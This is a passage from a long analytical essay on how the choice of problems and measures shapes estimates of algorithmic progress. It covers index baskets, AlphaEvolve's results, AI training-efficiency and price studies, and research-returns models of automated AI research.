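new-basket speedup = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + v₃s₃

In the example, the new shares are 50/85, 15/85 and 20/85, which again gives 236. So a researcher who has shares for only one date can calculate only one of the two indexes.

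The old basket understates the benefit because it doesn't account for people using more of whatever has become cheap. The new basket overstates the benefit because it values the extra use of C as if people would have been willing to pay for 20,000 hours of it, when they had only ever paid for 20.

Statisticians often compromise with the geometric mean of the two indexes, known as the Fisher index, which here gives a speedup of 19. It is also reasonable to assume that people always spend the same share of their computing time on each problem. The right average is then a geometric mean weighted by those shares, 2^0.3 × 1,000^0.2, or 4.9. These compromises usually give similar answers for ordinary goods, because prices seldom change a thousandfold relative to one another. They can differ widely for algorithms, so it seems more honest to report the results for both baskets than a single figure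 between them.

AI's energy use is a large-scale example of the difference between the baskets. The IEA says better software and hardware have cut the energy used per AI task by at least a factor of ten a year in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres consume today. A forecaster using an old basket of text queries would find that energy use per query had fallen sharply.

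But people now also use AI to generate video, reason through difficult problems and carry out multi-step tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query. That helps explain how AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in a year when energy per task fell sharply. Many of the new tasks have no earlier price for comparison, because no earlier system could do them. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with models that the old solvers could not finish. The fall in energy per task partly reflects better hardware, so it doesn't strictly measure algorithmic progress. The prices AI companies charge for output have similar problems.

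### How importance and progress affect each other

Compute shares also affect which problems get into the sample. Suppose a researcher surveys computing time today and studies every problem with a share of at least 10%. If use hasn't changed since the speedups in the example, A now takes 77% of the time, B takes 23% and C takes 0.03%. The researcher studies A and B, finds speedups of 1 and 2, and leaves out C, which improved a thousandfold.

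Problems whose algorithms improve slowly tend to keep a large share of the cost because they stay expensive. Choosing problems by their present cost can therefore lower the measured rate of progress. Economists call a similar pattern Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

It can also push the rate up. If use of C grew 10,000-fold instead of staying the same, C would take 200 of 265 hours, or 75% of the time. It would then enter the sample because its algorithm had improved so much, while B, with 6%, would drop out. A problem takes more computing time than before if its use grows by a larger factor than its speedup.

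Machine learning looks like a case of this kind. It made up very little of NERSC's workload in 2017, and AI-focused data centres now use about a third of the electricity of all data centres. These cover very different sets of machines, but the upward trend is clear. Better algorithms surely contributed to it, as did better chips and heavy investment.

Using shares from the start of the period would avoid both errors and follow Grace's rule of choosing what to measure before seeing the results. But such a sample can miss problems that become important later. For example, choosing problems by their share of NERSC's computers in 2017 would have left out machine learning.

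Economic importance may also cause faster progress, since companies and researchers put more effort into problems that cost a lot of money. This doesn't bias an estimate of how fast important problems improve, but it does bias any estimate that assumes neglected problems would improve at the same rate.

### Secret methods and outdated code

Companies often have good reason to keep a valuable algorithm to themselves. Google had used an improved scheduling formula for over a year before its AI laboratory announced it in May 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A study that ended in 2024 would have missed the improvement, and one that relied on publication dates would have assigned it to the wrong year. Many companies never publish such improvements, so public records probably understate progress on commercially valuable problems, by an amount that nobody outside these companies knows.

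The opposite error is to measure the best known algorithm when most people use a worse one. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives several examples. One concerns a simple translation method once included in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The method counted how often each French word and each English word appeared in matching sentences.

The library's code checked every possible pair of words against every sentence. With 30,000 words in each language there are 900 million pairs, and with 100,000 sentences that makes 90 trillion checks. Going through the sentences once and counting only the pairs that occur in them is much quicker. If each sentence has about ten words, there are about 100 pairs per sentence, or 10 million in total. This method needs 9 million times fewer operations and required no new theory.

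The essay also mentions an algorithm published by Facebook for estimating how close people are to their friends. It took n⁴ steps for a person with n friends, which was reduced to n² with some thought. For someone with 500 friends, that is a 250,000-fold speedup. Running times also vary widely for basic operations. The programmer multiplied two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in about 40 milliseconds using a standard library, while a simple version written in plain Python took more than 130 seconds.

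These examples are one programmer's memories, written to persuade readers that large gains from algorithms are normal, so they are likely to be unusually dramatic. They show that large gaps exist, but not how common such gaps are. One commenter on the essay thought most software had become less efficient over time because faster hardware let programmers be careless. If so, the code in use may sometimes have got worse while the best known algorithms improved.

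Slow adoption can cancel most of a large speedup. If a new algorithm is 1,000 times faster but only half of the old computing work moves to it, total computation falls to 50.05% of what it was, a speedup of just under 2. When the remaining users switch later, total computation falls sharply again, although nobody has discovered a better algorithm. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to measure progress in the best known algorithm or in the algorithms people use. The two rates agree only if the gap between the best algorithm and the typical one stays the same.

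### AlphaEvolve's savings and its matrix record

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the scheduling formula, has produced both valuable savings and mathematical records, so its results show how much measures of progress differ. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. Large language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the results and gives the models some of the better versions when requesting more changes. After many rounds, the best program may be very different from the original.

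Novikov and colleagues report these results, among others:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain on the task itself | Gain on the larger workload |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for ranking machines | Less wasted capacity | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix-multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| Attention code for running a large model | 32% faster | Not given |
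| Method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Not given |

The scheduling problem is to avoid stranding capacity. If jobs use up all of a machine's processors while half of its memory is free, no other job can use that memory. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processors that a new job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula scores the machine as

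−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with high scores. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 free processors and 16 GB free would give up half of each, so it scores −3. A machine with 8 free processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its processors but only an eighth of its memory. The formula thus favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly.

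Google first tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then measured the 0.7% gain after putting the formula into use. That measurement is therefore better evidence than most benchmark results. The gain is tiny next to Grötschel's factor of 43,000, but it applies to all of a very large company's computing.

The training result illustrates Amdahl's law. Training Gemini, Google's family of language models, involves multiplying very large matrices. The code for this splits each matrix into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. The rule made the code 23% faster but reduced total training time by only 1%, which implies that the code had accounted for about 5% of that time. Using AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spent tuning the code from months to days.

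The 4 × 4 matrix record also concerns matrix multiplication, but it has a very different kind of value. The standard method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method can be used twice on a 4 × 4 matrix, by treating it as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

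This was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, though methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Nobody can apply those methods repeatedly to larger matrices, as they can with Strassen's method, and that repeated use is what makes Strassen's method useful. An earlier program had also reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1.

The new method saves about 2% of the multiplications on a single 4 × 4 product, and the saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly, as Strassen's can be. For matrices with about a million rows and columns, it is applied in ten rounds, and Strassen's method needs (49/48)^10, or about 1.23, times as many multiplications as the new one. Spread over 56 years, that is an improvement of 0.4% a year. The count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data, which the tiling rule reduced without removing any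 multiplications.

Neither kind of result would count as progress in Sherry and Thompson's census. It excludes heuristics like the scheduling formula, and better tiling doesn't change the growth rate of matrix multiplication. The new method for 4 × 4 matrices does have a slightly lower growth rate than Strassen's, but the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 already had a much lower one. Weighting by compute share would give the scheduling and training results a little weight and the matrix record none until someone uses it, whereas a mathematician would probably rank the matrix record above the other two.

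AlphaEvolve's results are a selected sample too. It works only on problems where a program can score the answer automatically. Novikov and colleagues report its success rate in mathematics, where it matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%. But for Google's own systems they describe four projects, all successful, so it is hard to tell how often such projects fail.

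### Follow-ups in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further gains, including one in Spanner, one of the three data platforms that Gonzalez and colleagues had profiled. Spanner regularly merges and rewrites its stored data, so it writes more to storage than users ask it to. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging, which reduced the ratio of data written to data users asked to write by 20%. The company also reports that new compiler strategies cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

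Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up some of its simulation models about fourfold. These figures are Google's own, from an article promoting the system. The article doesn't give compute shares for them, so a reader can't convert them into a saving on the whole workload, as is possible with the 1% for Gemini. The 20% for Spanner is a reduction in the amount of data written, and a reader can't tell how much computing time it saved.

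More of this progress may stay private. Google Cloud now encourages businesses to run AlphaEvolve on their proprietary data and algorithms, and those businesses need not publish what they find.

Researchers elsewhere have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Its developers could compare the two systems because the problems and scores were public. They could not have done so for the scheduling formula, because Google tested it on records of its own data centres.

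## Problems chosen because they resemble AI

Since about 2020, forecasters have mostly measured AI itself, first programs that classify photographs and then language models. They do this because they can learn little from the textbook census or the public data on compute shares about how fast AI is getting cheaper to build.

Forecasters usually want the rate of algorithmic progress so that they can multiply it by the growth in computing power. If developers train a model with 10 times more computation, using algorithms that need a third as much computation for the same result, it should match a model trained with the old algorithms and 30 times more computation. Forecasters call this product effective compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018, a factor of 300,000, by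 a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get 7.5 million. The largest runs included game-playing and language systems, but the factor of 25 came from classifying photographs, so the calculation applied a gain measured on one problem to others. Hernandez and Brown called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper.

### How researchers measure training efficiency

A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve its answers. The training computation is the number of additions and multiplications this takes.

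Asymptotic complexity doesn't help here, because nobody can prove how many training steps a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers normally report higher scores and leave out how much computation they took. Gains in accuracy are also hard to compare, even when they are the same size. Going from 89% to 94% eliminates fewer than half of the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% eliminates all but about one in 500.

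Hernandez and Brown fixed the score and compared the cost, as one would with linear programming solvers. They chose the score of AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled images, and 79.1% of the time its five best guesses included the right label. For each later network, they worked out the cost of reaching the same accuracy:

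training computation = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the collection

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Together, these reduced computation by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to halving it every 16 months, or a speedup of about 1.7 times a year.

The 44-fold figure depends on some small decisions. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks' adjustments shrank during training. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, though it hardly affected the networks' final accuracy. They also counted only the final training run, which excludes the automated search through many possible designs that produced part of EfficientNet's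 design.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

The first estimates for images and text are now mostly history, though forecasters still use them.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results for 124 ImageNet models instead of training their own. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on computation, the amount of training data and the year. They found that a year of algorithmic progress raised accuracy roughly as much as using 2.5 times the computation would.

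*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to text in 2024. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and its score is usually perplexity, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

| Study | Data | Method | Time for the required computation to halve |
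|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, 2012–2019 | Retrained networks to AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 124 models on ImageNet | Fitted an equation to published results | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 231 models on three text collections, 2012–2023 | Fitted an equation to published results | 8 months (5 to 14) |

The first two rows concern the same task, but they differ partly because of the score that researchers hold fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from their equation a halving time of 7.7 months for reaching 60% accuracy on the first guess, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%. The last would mean a speedup of roughly 250,000 times a year. An early network might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to match today's best, so at a high enough score nearly all progress looks algorithmic.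 Models that old solvers couldn't finish cause the same problem in Bixby's and Koch's work.

Progress was faster on other AI tasks. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 61-fold over three years, halving every six months. For the video game Dota 2, the halving time was 25 days, but that figure came from a single research group rerunning its own project two months later.

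For language models, the eight-month halving time implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that the data don't directly show a gain close to that size. That is because no early researcher trained an old-style model large enough to make the comparison.

Forecasters then have to decide how far such a rate applies to other systems. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool for very advanced AI, starts from the rate for computer vision, about 2.5 times a year. Progress towards very advanced AI might be faster or slower than progress in classifying photographs, so the tool adjusts the rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", whose value has to be guessed.

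### Why photographs and text prediction

AI researchers work on thousands of tasks, and which of them got measured depended largely on which records had been published. Hernandez and Brown required a task to be hard enough to show that improvements work at scale. It also had to have attracted long-standing interest, with general agreement that progress had been large, and to have enough public information, or working public code, to make an estimate easily.

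The second requirement selects tasks by the result being measured, because a task on which AI had barely improved could not qualify. They acknowledged this and suspected that heavily funded problems tend to be ones where researchers are making progress. They said they would like measurements on tasks that failed their criteria, such as certain kinds of reasoning, where the gains might be small.

Most ImageNet papers gave the model's accuracy but not the total training computation, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They either counted operations from the network's design or multiplied the training time by the speed of the chips, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum. This worked because image classifiers were small and well documented.

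For text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* used two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection, because researchers had tested models on them for many years. It gathered more than 400 models but could use only about 60% of them, because the others lacked a publication date, a usable score, a parameter count or the size of the training data. Few models dated from before 2017, and nobody knows whether the poorly documented ones improved at the same rate.

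### When better algorithms and bigger datasets go together

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be distorted even when the records are complete, because developers choose how much data and computation to use, and their choice may depend on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025) explained this problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

Suppose that with fixed algorithms, using ten times as much training data cuts a model's loss by 20%. Two laboratories train models in the same year. The second uses ten times as much data as the first, and also uses secret methods that cut the loss by a further 10%. Its loss is 28% lower, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A researcher who knows only the losses and the dataset sizes attributes the whole 28% to the extra data.

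A few years later, typical datasets are ten times larger and losses are 40% lower. The extra data multiplies losses by 0.8, so algorithms account for the remaining factor of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which is equivalent to having 19 times more data. But the researcher overestimates the effect of data, using 0.72 instead of 0.8. This gives a factor of 0.6/0.72 = 0.83 for algorithms, which the researcher, relying on the same overestimate, equates to only 3.6 times more data. If the laboratory with more data had instead had methods that were worse by the same 10%, the researcher would have equated the gain from algorithms to more than 2,000 times more data.

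In Whitfill's version, the fitted equation is

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − g × year

and the rate of algorithmic progress is g/β. If laboratories with better hidden methods use more data, the estimate of β is too high and the rate comes out too low. If they use less data, the rate comes out too high.

Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the error could be. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, generated losses that followed a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and estimated that rate from the simulated data. The average estimate was 16.5% a year when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These rates are continuously compounded, so a true yearly factor of 1.57 was estimated as 1.18 or 2.53. The results depend on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories,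 which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

We don't know which correlation holds. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without the largest dataset, and so have little reason to collect more data.

Controlled experiments suggest that the 2024 rate is too high. With the algorithm held fixed, they give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. On a first pass, that would mean the study overstated the yearly growth rate about ninefold. Whitfill adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

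### Newer estimates from many benchmarks

The text collections also stopped being a good measure of what AI systems can do. Models improve so fast that a single benchmark often becomes too easy within months, but benchmarks can be combined if some of the same models were tested on them. If models A and B took one test and B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way.

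They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training computation:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The yearly saving in computation is e raised to the power (yearly rise in b)/k. With b rising by 0.297 a year and k at 0.168, the saving is a factor of about 6 a year.

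To avoid the problem that Whitfill described, Ho and colleagues estimated k only within families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Llama with four models each, so the central estimate rests on twelve models from Meta, which published unusually full details. Taken separately, the three families give yearly factors of about 5, 4 and 20. The researchers trusted the 20 less but had no strong reason to leave it out. Including the remaining uncertainty, the range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

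The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The textbook census has the same weighting problem with self-balancing trees.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, which also published Grace's report, estimated a much higher rate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. For each level of an overall capability index, the author drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each reached that level with less training computation than any model before it.

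The lines had different slopes, so the overall rate depends heavily on how one combines them. The median slope gives a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

MIRI's figure differs from 6 partly because it covers only the most efficient models. Ho and colleagues' central estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. MIRI's figure also includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

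In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter argued that the estimate was too high because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, to have seen the questions during training, or to have been trained in reasoning. The author replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but agreed that it might make the comparison unfair. A reasoning model uses more computation to answer each question, so some of the computation saved in training may be used in answering questions instead.

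Most of the measured gain might come from better training data rather than new algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Better data reduces the computation needed for the same result, so it fits the definition of algorithmic progress used here. But a forecaster who expects researchers to keep finding better algorithms would want to know how much of the past rate of progress came from better data. Epoch AI also estimates that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain figures almost tenfold.

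### Gains that grow with the size of the model

Experiments can get around the gaps in published records. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9, because some of their effects overlap. Including savings that other researchers had reported still left the total below 100, far from 22,000.

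The researchers then varied the size of the models. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Most are now transformers, which can look back at all the earlier words directly. The advantage of transformers grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

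Extending these curves to the larger training runs of 2023 gives the following savings:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

This comes to about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more at larger scales. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain Moore's law would give over ten years. Input size had a similar effect in the textbook census.

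The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each word, which saves a factor of about two compared with an ordinary transformer. Suppose that developers invent nothing more and train larger mixture-of-experts models every year. The saving over ordinary transformers would stay at about two, so measured progress would be zero. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the saving over LSTMs would grow by 63% a year, so a forecaster using LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though developers had invented nothing new.

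Their total relies on a long extrapolation, from scaling tests on models with at most 29 million parameters to 2023 training runs that used about 10^22 operations. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, which would shrink the largest factor in the table. When the researchers made the gap between the two curves 25% wider or narrower, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

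*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much lower estimate of the transformer's advantage, about 7 times at the scale of 2023's largest models, with a range from 3 to 46. Its equation assumes that switching to a transformer reduces the loss by a fixed percentage, so it can't show an advantage that grows steadily with scale. The paper also compares transformers with a mixture of older and newer alternatives rather than a basic LSTM.

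### From training costs to prices

These studies all measure tasks that customers don't pay for, such as predicting the text of old Wikipedia articles, though models that predict text well are usually better at useful work too. Prices reflect economic importance more closely, and companies have to publish them even when they keep everything else private.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write, and companies charge for them by the million. For models on the frontier of price and performance, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, the fall was nearly half as large.

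Prices can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. Chips get cheaper, companies cut their profit margins, and engineers find ways to keep the chips busier. In a contest called DawnBench, for example, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, but the number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years, as Hernandez and Brown point out.

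To remove the effect of profit margins, *The Price of Progress* looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Hardware improves slowly by comparison, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. The remaining factor was about 3 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data.

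This is a sensible way to separate the causes, but it assumes that companies selling open-weight models kept roughly the same margins throughout. If they cut their margins too, some of the 3 is due to competition. Prices of closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on one benchmark dropped suddenly without a similar drop for open ones, which suggests that competition can be important.

The method also works least well on the task closest to paid work. The three benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. The science questions provided 138 price points from 93 models, while the software repairs provided 21 from 19 models. Almost all of those 19 models were closed, so the researchers couldn't estimate the algorithmic part for that task. Even within the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores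 and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, compares this factor of 3 with the eight-month halving time for language models and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the factor of 3 concerns the cost of using a model and the eight-month figure concerns the cost of training one. These costs could change at different rates, for example if developers spend more on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown did find similar rates for both, though from very few data points.

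### Price per token and price per task

A price index for AI also has to account for new models. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a better one arrives at the same price. An index that tracks the price of each existing model shows no change, although customers can now get more for their $10. A quality-adjusted index counts the improvement as a fall in price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared the two methods for January 2025 to July 2026. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, while the index of existing models fell by about 7%. The entire fall in the quality-adjusted price came from the measure of capability.

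That makes the capability scale crucial, since someone has to decide not only which model is better but by how much. The study tested the scale by removing six doubtful anchors, the reference points that set its spacing. The ranking of the models didn't change, but under some ways of handling measurement error, the yearly decline slowed by 0.40 to 0.51 log units, about as much as the entire headline decline of 0.51. Under the method chosen in advance, the slowdown was smaller and could have been zero.

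A fall of 40% a year is also much smaller than the yearly fall by a factor of 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress*. The studies cover different periods, and *The Price of Progress* tracks only models that offered the best value at the time. It also measures the price of reaching a benchmark score instead of the price of a token.

A task's price is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If tokens become five times cheaper but a new model uses ten times as many, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* includes token counts for its benchmarks and gives this as one reason its rates are lower than earlier ones based on token prices alone. *The Price of Intelligence* has no monthly token counts, so it can't establish whether tasks got cheaper.

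According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a coding task done by an AI agent takes on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single reasoning question. The agent works through many steps on its own and keeps rereading the material it has gathered. Token use also differs greatly between attempts at the same task. The factor of 3,500 isn't a price increase, because coding tasks and single questions are different products. But as customers move from questions to agents, they can infer less about their bill from the average price per token.

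Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On the science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. A company that always used the best model therefore probably saw its costs rise, even though the cost of matching the previous year's quality fell.

### The missing frontier models

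Researchers know least about how the most valuable systems were trained. As of October 2026, there seem to be no public estimates of the computation used to train the closed frontier models released this year. Studies of training efficiency therefore depend on older models and on the developers that still publish details.

Secrecy can bias the measured rate in either direction. Suppose a closed model is the first to reach some level of capability, using 10 units of computation, but its developer keeps that figure secret. The first model on public record to reach that level uses 40 units, and a later one uses 2. The public record shows a 20-fold gain, but the real gain was fivefold. If another secret model reached the same level with half a unit, however, the real gain was also 20-fold.

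*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* says that missing models should usually make its estimate too low, but that the estimate could be too high where the series starts with an inefficient model, such as one of xAI's Grok models. It also notes that several capability levels without those models still gave estimates of 16 to 26 times a year.

Prices provide some of the missing data on closed models, but a customer can't tell from a price how much computation the developer used for training or how much of each payment is profit.

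## How the choice of problems changes forecasts of AI research

Forecasters also use measured rates of progress to judge whether progress will speed up. AI systems already write code for the companies that build them. If they come to do most of the research that improves AI software, better software will let companies run more of these systems, or better ones, which will improve the software further. Progress could then accelerate, or it could slow down because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

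The outcome depends heavily on how much improvement a given increase in research effort produces. Grace wanted to know this in 2013 but had data mostly on results. Researchers have since estimated it for several kinds of software, and some of their estimates imply acceleration while others imply slowdown.

### The research equation

*Estimating Idea Production* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

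growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, so doubling A halves the computation needed for the same result. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

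Suppose both exponents are 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate, and it takes twice as many of them to restore the old pace. In general, growth stays constant only if the growth rate of I, multiplied by λ, equals the growth rate of A, multiplied by β. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

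where the second equality holds only in steady growth. If r is 2 and research input grows by 10% a year, efficiency can keep growing by 20% a year.

### When software does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to A. Replacing I with A in the equation, and letting θ absorb the constant of proportionality, gives

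growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, growth accelerates if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. Growth slows if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is exactly 1.

The estimates for computer chess are 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, so the exponent λ − β is −0.084 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the one before. For computer vision, the estimates are about 1.41 and 0.99, so each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the one before. If the first doubling took nine months, the second would take less than seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the exponents would have to change at some point.

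When r is slightly below 1, progress slows but doesn't necessarily stop soon. With the chess exponents, software could become 1,000 times more efficient before the doubling time grew by 80%. A forecaster also needs to know how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, which r doesn't determine.

The threshold of 1 relies on several assumptions:

- AI systems do all of the research, including deciding what to try. If people still have to do part of it, they may hold up the rest.
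- A measures the efficiency of the AI systems that do the research, and running more of them adds research input in proportion.
- A shortage of computation for experiments doesn't hold the research back.
- The exponents stay the same when AI systems replace people and as software improves.

Reinvesting money from AI could lower the threshold for accelerating growth. In an appendix, *Estimating Idea Production* models an economy that produces A × K^α, where K is its capital, and reinvests part of the output. If research input grows with K, growth accelerates when r + α is above 1. With α at 0.3, r would only have to exceed 0.7, which the chess estimate of 0.825 does.

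### Estimates for five kinds of software

| Software | Measured progress in efficiency | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 0.825 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
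| SAT solvers | Doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its row measures the number of trials needed rather than the amount of computation.

A forecaster who used the central estimate for chess would predict that automated AI research slows down, while one who used any of the other four would predict that it speeds up. But most of the estimates are too uncertain to settle the direction even for one kind of software. The intervals for linear programming, computer vision and reinforcement learning all include 1, and the chess estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

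SAT is the exception, and its data on progress is the weakest. *Estimating Idea Production* derives the two-year doubling time for SAT by combining the traditional doubling time for hardware, also two years, with the finding by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But that finding rests on counts of solved instances, which don't convert neatly into speedups, so the high estimate for SAT is poor evidence that AI research would accelerate.

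The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of efficiency over about a decade. Each of the other four estimates uses a single measured rate of progress, although the equation has three unknown constants. So for each of these, the researchers started with a wide range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the one measured rate to narrow it. This method shows how much a single measurement can narrow the range if the equation is right, but it can't test the equation. The researchers acknowledge that the results also depend on their starting assumptions.

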